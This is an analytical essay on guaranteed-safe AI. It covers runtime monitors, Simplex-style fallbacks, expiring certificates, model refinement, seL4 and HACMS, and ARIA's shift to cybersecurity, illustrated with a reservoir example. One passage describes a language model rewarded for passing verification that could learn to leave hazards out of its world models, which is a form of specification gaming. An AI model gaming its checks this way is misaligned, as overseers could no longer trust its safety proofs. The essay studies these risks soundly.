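Conservative bounds and weighted theories are both meant to cover the truth before the AI system acts. The proponents' second main reply is that a model may start out wrong, as long as people or machines catch its errors in use and repair them before they do harm. Ammann proposes a *runtime monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model allows and switches the system to a more cautious mode if the two disagree. With the table-tennis robot, for example, a monitor could detect balls leaving the bat at angles the model rules out and hand control to a backup.

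### What a monitor checks

Engineers can already generate such monitors automatically. Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) builds on their method ModelPlex, which uses formal proof to derive a formula from a verified model. A computer can evaluate this formula on sensor readings to test whether the model allows the change from the previous reading to the present one. With the reservoir's gates shut, a rise from 80 to 86 in an hour passes, because 6 units is within the limit of 8, and a rise from 80 to 90 fails. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), the robot stops if a check fails, so that it at least doesn't drive into anything.

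*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex as a rigorous way to transfer a proof about a model to the real machine. The proof transfers only for the steps the monitor has already checked. The model would pass every check through thirty years of inflows below 8 units and still be wrong about the inflow in a warm spring after a snowy winter.

A monitor can veto a bad decision before it has any effect. If the AI system orders the gates to stay shut at 95, the monitor can block the order before it reaches them. But the monitor can detect snowmelt only once the water is in the reservoir. Mitsch and Platzer point out that software can often suspend itself and try something else after an error, whereas a physical system can't go back in time. Their recovery theorem for model errors shows that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had taken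 over at the last state that still matched the model, but the system has already left that state by the time a reading shows the mismatch.

### What takes over

Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. A monitor therefore needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state.

In the traditional Simplex architecture, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground by using a fixed backup manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. It also describes a second approach, which assumes nothing about the backup controller and checks its plans during operation.

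Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. Their backup can be a neural network, and it can make mistakes. At the reservoir, each hour would go like this:

1. The AI system proposes an order for the gates, such as keeping them shut.
2. The backup controller extends the order into a plan, such as "shut for now, then open and stay open".
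3. A decision module checks that the plan keeps the level within the limit for ever, whatever inflow the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first order. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next order in the plan it already had.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a stored safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. The proof doesn't have to show that the AI system's overall strategy is safe, only that a safe plan will still be available after the next command. In one simulated case study, neural networks flying a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

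Ammann likes this design because the verifier only has to check the AI system's actions a couple of steps ahead. The backup plan still has to be safe forever, which is manageable if it can end in a harmless state. A car can pull over and stop, and aircraft can fly in circles that don't cross, but an economy has no obvious harmless state.

The design also doesn't protect against a wrong model. Mehmood and colleagues assume the model is accurate and don't consider this too demanding, since traditional control theory assumes the same. That seems fair for aircraft. At the reservoir, though, the module would accept "open the gates" as a safe plan at 92, because it uses the same inflow limit of 8 as the certificate. If a monitor then finds that the limit is wrong, the stored plan is no longer proven safe.

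Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial solution in their example of a self-driving car. The car has a backup system with a smaller specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions. The main system might have to drive lawfully and smoothly in ordinary traffic, while the backup only has to avoid hitting anything in almost any traffic. An error in the main model then doesn't necessarily disable the backup.

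### Certificates that expire

Unlike a monitor, a time limit works even if nobody has noticed a problem. Certificates that lapse unless the verifier renews them keep a model's ranges from growing, and they also limit how long an old error stays in force. If the reservoir's certificate lapses every midnight, each renewal uses the latest version of the model, so a level of 92 can stay certified for at most a day after someone corrects the inflow limit.

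Renewing a certificate doesn't make the model more accurate. If the inflow limit has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each hour, a one-day certificate gives 99.8 per cent confidence and a one-year certificate gives 42 per cent. Renewing the one-day certificate every day for a year still gives only 42 per cent confidence over the whole year. Short certificates reduce the risk only if somebody learns something between renewals, or refuses to renew when conditions look unfamiliar. The verifier also has to finish each new proof before the current certificate lapses.

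### Will the alarm come in time?

Suppose the river brings 10 units in an hour for the first time. The gates are shut, the water comes in steadily, and the monitor reads the gauge continuously.

If the level starts at 80, it should reach at most 88 within the hour under the model. The water passes 88 after 48 minutes, so the monitor raises the alarm and the backup orders the gates to open. They open an hour later, with the level at 98. The monitor has detected the model's error, and the town has not flooded. Without the monitor, the backup would have waited until the level reached 92, the highest level certified under the model, and the water would have reached 102 before the gates opened.

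If the level was 92, the model allows anything up to 100, so only a reading above 100 would contradict it, and by then the overflow has begun. A more detailed model, with a limit for every minute, could trigger the alarm almost at once. But the gates would still take an hour, and the level would reach 102 in that time.

More generally, if the level is L when the unusual inflow begins, the alarm sounds at L + 8. The river then adds r more units while the gates respond, so the alarm is in time only if

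L + 8 + r ≤ 100

For an inflow of 10 units an hour, L can be at most 82, and for 12 it can be at most 80. An AI system told to store as much water as possible will spend much of its time at 92. Optimisation therefore undermines monitoring, because it uses up the margin in which an observation could show that the model is wrong before an accident happens.

Correction in use depends on three conditions:

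1. The deviation shows up in something that people or instruments measure.
2. It shows up early enough for the fallback to finish before the harm occurs.
3. There is a fallback that is safe in the world, and not just in the model that has turned out to be wrong.

Mitsch and Platzer note that the variables that determine a model's accuracy may be impossible to measure, so even a good monitor may have to draw conclusions from other variables. Sometimes this works well. The reservoir's model doesn't include snow, but the monitor would detect snowmelt because it arrives as inflow.

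The monitor can't catch an omission if everything in the model stays within its allowed range. If the model has no variable for the river below the dam, the gates could flood a town downstream without any check failing. The monitor would also miss a trapped float, because the float's readings agree with the model however high the water rises.

Errors in probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose that, according to the model, inflow exceeds 8 units in one hour in 10,000, but the true rate is one in 1,000. A single such hour doesn't contradict the model. If the hours are independent, the chance of four or more in a year is about 1 per cent under the model. After four, the hydrologist would therefore have good reason to doubt it. Four such hours would take five and a half months on average, and the reservoir could overflow during any of them.

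Some harms give no warning in time to correct the model. For example, a drug that causes cancer after ten years produces no alarming readings until many people have already taken it.

Designers can gain time to correct the model by forbidding some levels that it would certify. If the gates start to open whenever the level passes 80, a first inflow of 12 raises the water only to 92, and the monitor exposes the error, though this gives up some storage. The operators could then raise the limit gradually as they gained experience, but they might well raise it too soon. Even ten springs without heavy snowmelt would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly chance of heavy snowmelt of up to 26 per cent.

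### Removing behaviours and adding them

A failed check shows that a model is wrong, but not how to repair it. *Model refinement* can mean removing behaviours from a model or adding them, and each requires a different kind of information.

Counterexample-guided refinement, a standard technique in formal verification, starts with an overapproximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and some impossible ones, and removes impossible behaviours as the verifier finds them. With gates that take nine hours to open, the verifier could not certify any water level using the cautious reservoir model, because the model let the worst hour repeat. The verifier's counterexample is a run of nine wet hours that brings 108 units of water. A program checks this run against a more detailed model, which tracks the snow on the hills and allows at most 40 units in nine hours. The counterexample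 is therefore a false alarm, so the program adds the 40-unit limit to the simple model and runs the verifier again, which now certifies levels up to 60. If the detailed model had allowed the wet run, the rejection would have stood.

This kind of refinement leaves earlier certificates valid, because a plan that is safe under all the old behaviours is also safe under the ones that remain. But it can never add an ice dam to the model. The detailed model determines which counterexamples are real, and if it has no ice dams either, the verifier will never produce a counterexample that contains one. Refinement can also make the model worse, because if the snow survey was too low, the new limit rules out a flood that could happen.

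Adding a behaviour to the model requires evidence from the world. At the reservoir, the gauge shows 10 units in an hour, the monitor reports a mismatch, and the backup opens the gates. The hydrologist traces the mismatch to the snow and adds it to the model. The verifier then repeats its checks and withdraws any certificate for a level above 88.

The reading shows only that the inflow limit must be at least 10. A modeller who replaced 8 with 10 would certify a level of 90, and the next inflow of 12 would flood the town. The hydrologist sets the limit at 12, which gives a level of 88, because she understands how fast snow can melt. If nobody understands the model, the machine that wrote it has to explain the reading, and people may not be able to tell whether its explanation is right.

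*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies similar checks to a formal model of safe driving. Monitors flag when a traffic simulation and the formal model differ, which helps engineers correct the model or the car's software. This is cheaper and safer than waiting for mismatches to appear on the road. But the simulator is also a model, and if both models omit the same thing, the monitors will not flag it.

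*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) automates some of the repairs with programs that change a model and its safety proof together. One program adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, makes the controller more cautious to allow for it, and adjusts the proof to match. Designers use these programs to prepare a set of candidate models in advance. During use, the AI system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and discards a candidate when an observation contradicts it.

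Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no collisions, while an earlier method had 204. The new models can allow behaviours that the original ruled out, so the method does more than prevent false alarms. However, it can only remove models from the set while the car is driving, so designers have to foresee the kinds of change that might be needed. The safety theorem also assumes that the set includes an accurate model from the start.

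Shrinking the set of candidate models would help less with the reservoir than with the car. Suppose the three candidates put the maximum inflow at 8, 12 and 60 units. The AI system has to start with the water level at 40, which is safe under all three. An inflow of 10 would rule out the first model, but the level would have to stay at 40 because of the third. Only an inflow above 60 could rule that one out, because it allows everything up to 60. The more cautious a model is, the harder it is to show from experience that its caution was unnecessary. The car's candidates made specific predictions, so ordinary driving could expose the wrong ones.

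### Agents that revise their own models

Delgrange's 2026 proposal combines learning, verification and refinement in one continuous process. A language model would write new world models, and the agent would track how reliable its current world model is in different places. If the estimated safety margin becomes too small, the verifier can reject a risky change of behaviour, send the agent to collect more data or have the world model revised.

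In one proposal's example, a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Under the proposal, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This is a promising way to deal with omissions, because someone only has to record where the robot has little experience and doesn't have to think of forklifts. It would help less with a forklift that uses the main corridor once a year, because the robot has plenty of experience there.

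Earlier work gives the proposal some support. Researchers have learned world models, measured how far they depart from the environment, and proved theorems about when an agent can safely change its behaviour based on such a model. But Delgrange says current error estimates often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and an adapting agent has neither. Nobody has demonstrated the whole process. Delgrange expects the generated programs may be inconsistent, verification may be too slow to repeat so often, and errors may grow as the model and the specification drift.

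The language model may also rewrite the specification. When a corridor is blocked, it revises the robot's specification, then writes a new world model. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model in training when its programs pass verification and penalising it for counterexamples. Unless accuracy counts for more than passing, the language model could learn to leave hazards out, because a model of a warehouse without forklifts is easier to prove safe than one with them.

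### What each revision costs

When a revision adds behaviours to the model, it can void certificates that people already rely on. Ammann wants proof checking to be incremental, so that adding a fact doesn't require rechecking the entire database. This should work well for a change that few proofs depend on, but in a model of an economy, a new account of how people respond to prices might affect almost every certificate.

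If an error in the model voids a certificate, systems already relying on it would have to switch to their backups, possibly all at once. Suppose twenty reservoirs on the same river use the same model of snowmelt, and each one's backup is to open its gates. When the monitor at one reservoir finds an error in the model, all twenty lose their certificates and release water. Each release is safe by itself, but together they could cause a flood.

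Every revision also gives the auditors more to read. Fulton and Platzer say that engineers must be able to understand machine-made models, because a safety guarantee always refers to a model. If the model changes every few hours, the system must either stay in its safe mode until reviewers catch up or run on a version that nobody has reviewed.

A monitor that checks the reservoir every hour and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks will open the gates unnecessarily about nine times a year. The owners will soon ask for a less sensitive monitor, which will also be slower to detect real errors.

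### Is a monitor pointless if there is a guarantee?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but he told Ammann that planning for it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". A guarantee would already rule out the failures that monitoring is meant to catch.

Ammann holds that the guarantee applies to the model, and that the monitor is a further layer of defence in case the model differs from the world. She says guaranteed-safe AI does not promise "100% safety". This answers the objection as far as the design is concerned, because the certificate assumes that inflow stays within 8 units and the monitor tests that assumption.

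The objection is stronger against the name "guaranteed-safe AI". Another participant in the discussion, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, thought "guaranteed" was a misnomer if the approach only adds imperfect layers of protection to others.

Ammann's programme might eventually certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system. Such a certificate could remain valid when the main model is wrong, but it would need another model, of how quickly things can go wrong and whether the backup will work. For the reservoir, that second model could consist of two claims, that the gorge carries at most 30 units an hour and that the gates open within an hour of the order. A few people could check both claims, but the backup would then have to take over at a level of 70. Storing any water above that level would still depend on the larger model being right.

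## Can the problem be avoided by keeping the model small?

The reservoir's backup needs a world model with only two claims, which a few people can check. Perhaps developers should seek guarantees only where a model that short is enough, and never build a model that nobody can audit.

Ammann draws a similar boundary in her 2025 reply to critics. She thinks guaranteed-safe AI suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, in which small measurement errors grow quickly. An error that doubles every two days, for example, is 32 times as large after ten. Her examples of a good fit are electricity grids, supply chains, and research and development. She doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because ordinary language is so open-ended that formally specifying safe conversation seems infeasible. She also excludes AI systems that could discover and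 exploit new physical principles by computation alone, presumably because a model based on known physics would not cover their plans.

Ammann expects many narrow applications to add up to broad use, because the same workflow could produce a model and a certificate for a grid, then a supply chain, then a factory. The tools would carry over, but each new model would need its own audit. If each audit took two experts three months, 1,000 applications would take 500 person-years. A rich country could afford this but might not find enough experts. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) cites a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide.

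Whether an audit can be that short depends on how much of the world the specification brings into the model.

| Case | Example of a specification | What the world model has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | No program can change another's memory without permission | The processor, its memory and what an attacker can do |
| DNA synthesiser | The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The list, the machine and ways of tampering with it |
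| Electricity grid | The voltage never drops below a set level | Lines, generators, weather, demand, breakdowns, operators and attackers |

### Software: a kernel and a helicopter

The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code. It runs with full privileges and keeps the other programs on a computer apart. Fisher and colleagues report that its developers needed about two person-years to design and write it, and 11 more to prove that it does what its specification requires. The proof has about 480,000 lines.

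In their original proof, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the compiler from this list for some types of processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

- about 340 lines of assembly code, on one type of processor, are correct
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right state
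- the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it
- no device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel

The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers say this assumption is false, because the proof does not cover timing. The theorem would still be true even if a program revealed a secret by running slightly faster or slower.

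An engineer can read this list in a few minutes. Checking it takes much longer, but each item identifies something specific, such as a piece of code to review or a device to leave out. The developers add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by other means.

DARPA's HACMS programme built seL4 and other verified software into vehicles and had a red team attack them. The programme assumed that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but could not touch the vehicle, and that the hardware was correct. Before the work began, the red team could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. After 16 months, the researchers had rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved three things about it:

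1. It is free of the memory errors that many attacks exploit.
2. It ignores any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorised sender.
3. It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The third theorem includes the words "that reaches it" because an attacker could still jam the radio. The red team then had six weeks to break in wirelessly and failed.

In the next, harder test, the researchers added an ordinary, unverified camera program, relied on seL4 to isolate it, and gave the red team full control of that part of the computer. They did much the same with a Boeing helicopter that can carry two people. In another six weeks, the red team could not get out of the isolated part or disrupt either vehicle's operation. During one quadcopter flight, the red team destroyed the camera program, and everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working.

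This is strong evidence that a small model can support a valuable guarantee. The model could stay small because the theorems concern messages and memory, not wind or trees. They would still hold if an authorised operator crashed the quadcopter into a wall. In the last phase, the researchers added a verified "geofence" that stops the vehicle from leaving a set area. That specification depends on the physical world, because the software can enforce it only if its position readings are accurate.

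Assumptions failed in this field too. Testers who ran random programs through C compilers found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the testers found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code. The developers have since repaired and verified the uncovered part. When the assumptions fit on a page, an error in one of them is fairly easy to find.

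AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs take. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes a team that used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into the proof language Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This specification is one sentence long and covers nothing outside the computer. She also cites a benchmark in which existing models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

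However, software is a small domain only if the specification concerns just the program's own behaviour. A proof that a program never triggers an unknown flaw in somebody else's database server would need a world model containing that server's code, and the code of every other system the program might contact.

### A DNA synthesiser with an approved list

Omohundro's synthesiser would make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, so its world model needs almost no biology. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, but the program only has to check whether the requested one is on the list.

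The rest of the model describes a machine. Someone who could bypass the checking program, or swap the chemicals so that the machine inserted the wrong letter, could make a forbidden sequence even if the program had no errors. Omohundro accepts that proofs against physical attacks need a model of the device and of a class of attackers, and that this goes beyond common practice today.

Even a machine working as intended would make some strands that are not on the list, because the chemistry is imperfect. If each letter were added correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of 200-letter strands would be entirely correct. The specification would therefore have to tolerate random errors, and the model would have to be detailed enough to prove that nobody can control which errors occur. This problem is manageable, and chemists can study it by measuring what the machine produces.

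The certificate also doesn't cover what happens after the DNA leaves the machine. People can join short pieces into longer ones, so the board would have to consider combinations as well as single sequences, and a list of 1,000 pieces gives a million ordered pairs. Anyone with an older synthesiser could ignore the list. A small model is enough for the machine, but the public is safe only if the board judges well and governments make every manufacturer install the check.

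### An electricity grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) proposes specifications as short as those for software. For example, the voltage must never drop below a certain level, or there must always be a certain number of minutes of backup power. Engineers understand power lines and transformers very well, so the part of the model that covers them could be accurate and auditable.

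But the voltage also depends on how much power people use and how much the wind and sun provide. Operators currently forecast demand partly from past patterns and partly from their own judgement about events such as big sports broadcasts. Dalrymple describes a combination of events that testers might never try, in which a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds reduce the solar supply. A world model has to allow for such combinations, or its certificates won't cover them.

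A grid with 5,000 components has about 12.5 million pairs that could fail together and 21 billion groups of three. Verifiers can often rule out harm for a whole class of failures at once, so nobody has to read every case. But people still have to decide how many simultaneous failures the model allows. A limit of two might be reasonable for accidents, but a cyberattack could disable ten substations at once. If the model allowed every component to fail, no grid could supply power.

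Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, so the grid seems to break Ammann's own rule. The best defence is that the model could allow any wind speed within wide limits, or rely only on forecasts for the next few hours, instead of predicting the weather itself. As at the reservoir, wide limits cost money. Grid operators already keep spare power stations running because they don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, and Dalrymple hopes that AI will reduce this expense. Much of the saving would therefore come from reducing a safety margin that also protects against errors in the model.

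Dalrymple says the guarantee holds only while the power grid's context is consistent with the mathematical model, and he wants operators to monitor continuously whether it is. A grid is a better candidate than an economy because its physics is known and engineers measure it constantly. But the grid's model would be far larger than seL4's list of assumptions and would have to describe people in some parts.

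### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally wanted to demonstrate its gatekeeper on physical systems such as grids. In April 2025, nine teams received funding for applied projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The projects included work with the drug company AstraZeneca on manufacturing and with Lindus Health on designing clinical trials.

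In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, which would have funded a single organisation. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably have selected none of the applicants.

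ARIA then also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple said this was because AI might change society sooner than he had assumed, and because people get feedback much faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. Such a firewall could stop hackers from opening the reservoir's gates, and the proof for it would not depend on any claims about rain.

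Ammann's thesis of May 2026 says the programme changed course because AI had progressed faster than expected and because a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme page adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Neither explanation mentions the difficulty of auditing world models, although the programme has moved to the field where the models are smallest.

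The 2026 thesis changes what comes first, but it still includes the hope of extending the tools to energy, transport, medical devices and industrial processes, and of making scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy more formal and easier to audit.

The earlier applied projects have produced useful groundwork. The SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising applications. It is now building and testing some of these with industrial partners. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from a project on electricity grids: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices, such as car chargers and heat pumps, within the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by quickly adjusting their power use.

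No applied project appears to have delivered a working system with a gatekeeper and a certificate by late 2026. The first round was preparatory and ARIA cancelled the second, so this doesn't show that the approach fails. But the case for small models in physical domains still lacks a public example from the programme. ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million in total, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is too early to expect results from them.

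### Consistency instead of correctness

Ammann suggests that verifiers of complicated scientific models might check consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker goal, because consistency requires only that a set of statements could all be true together, not that they are all true.

A consistency check would find no conflict in the reservoir's original model, with its limit of 8 units an hour, even though relying on it flooded the town. If someone added a patch saying that snowmelt can bring 12 units an hour, the check would report a conflict. That would show that at least one of the two claims was wrong, but not which.

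Suppose a model contains 20 logically independent yes-or-no claims. There are 1,048,576 ways to mark them true or false, all consistent, and only one is correct. A stricter check could also require the model to fit past data, but this may still leave many candidates. For example, two models of an economy could both fit thirty years of records and predict different effects from a new tax.

Consistency is still worth checking because a contradiction can invalidate every guarantee. In ordinary logic, anything follows from contradictory premises. If one line of the model caps inflow at 8 units and another records an inflow of 12 last April, a prover can derive that a level of 500 is safe. The proof checker would accept the proof, since every step follows the rules. Such contradictions are quite likely in a large model that thousands of machines and people have written in parts.

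A consistency check can protect the meaning of a certificate, but it can't establish that the model covers what may really happen, and Ammann doesn't claim it can. She says the goal for scientific models is "not certified autonomy" but better support for research and important decisions. People would use the model and remain responsible for the decision. That is a sensible use of an uncertain model, but it is a retreat from the 2024 paper, which proposed a climate agent whose actions would carry guarantees.

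### Would unrestricted systems win?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds approves of using AI to write verified software but doubts that it can replace generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using it for those tasks and will still have to deal with the risks. He also thinks that restricting AI to tools would be unstable, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having it write the answer as commands for a robot.

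The point about explicit software applies only partly to guaranteed-safe AI, which allows the controller to be a neural network if a verifier can certify what it does. A certified grid controller could therefore compete well with an uncertified one, especially if insurers or regulators trusted it more. But the objection holds for tasks that nobody can specify, such as conversation, management or open-ended research. These tasks make up much of what people want from general AI. Ammann's boundary excludes at least conversation.

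Regulation could remove the competition. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to have to demonstrate that sufficiently dangerous AI is safe before using it. If every country enforced such a rule, an uncertified system could not win customers by being more capable. But this depends on the international agreement that ARIA now considers less likely. Omohundro wrote that control would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate, but he thought recent small models suggested that even AI on a phone might become capable of harm.

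He and Ammann therefore emphasise defence more. If verified software protects power stations, banks and laboratories, an unrestricted AI system can do less damage, whoever built it. Such protection is already needed. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Better security would also make it harder to steal a powerful model from the company that trained it.

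Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest complaint is that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of near-future general AI to argue that it is important, though he acknowledges that these are often different advocates. Ammann reasonably replies that guaranteed-safe AI is one part of a portfolio and not a cure for all AI risk, but in doing so concedes much of the complaint. A verified firewall won't stop an AI system from persuading someone to do harm, or from building its own equipment somewhere that nobody has secured. Omohundro called the problem of hidden AI systems potentially huge and said he did not yet understand its dynamics very well.

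### When small models are joined

A collection of narrow applications keeps its models small only if people can certify the applications separately. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which HACMS used, is a technique for doing this. Each component has a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. To certify the whole, a verifier checks that each component's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee. This doesn't require looking inside the components again, so an auditor can concentrate on the contracts.

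The danger lies in assuming that the surroundings will stay the same when the new systems will change them. Suppose 20 houses share a transformer that can supply 100 kilowatts. Together they use up to 50 kilowatts for everything except cars, and each has a 7-kilowatt car charger. In past records, no more than five cars ever charged at once. An AI controller for one charger gets a certificate on the assumption that at most five neighbours are charging, because the total would then be at most 50 + 35 + 7 = 92 kilowatts, which is below the transformer's limit.

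The controller works well, so all 20 households install it. Every copy picks the same cheap hour at night, and demand rises to as much as 190 kilowatts. Each certificate was valid, but its assumption, which had been true for years, became false because every household had installed the controller.

A better contract would limit each charger to 2.5 kilowatts, which is safe however many cars are charging. The model would stay small, but each household would get only about a third of its charger's power, even when nobody else was using theirs. A coordinator could share out the spare capacity, but it would need a model of the whole street, then of the connected streets, and eventually of the grid.

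ARIA does not seem to expect models to stay small. Ammann's thesis calls for infrastructure that can handle formal models and proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. It also calls for extending verification from isolated components to whole systems, and from software alone to software that depends on physical processes and random events. A model of such a system can stay small if every interaction has to pass through a narrow connection, as the camera program's did under seL4 on the quadcopter. Rivers, markets and neighbours have no such connection by default, and where engineers can build one, it usually limits what the system can do.
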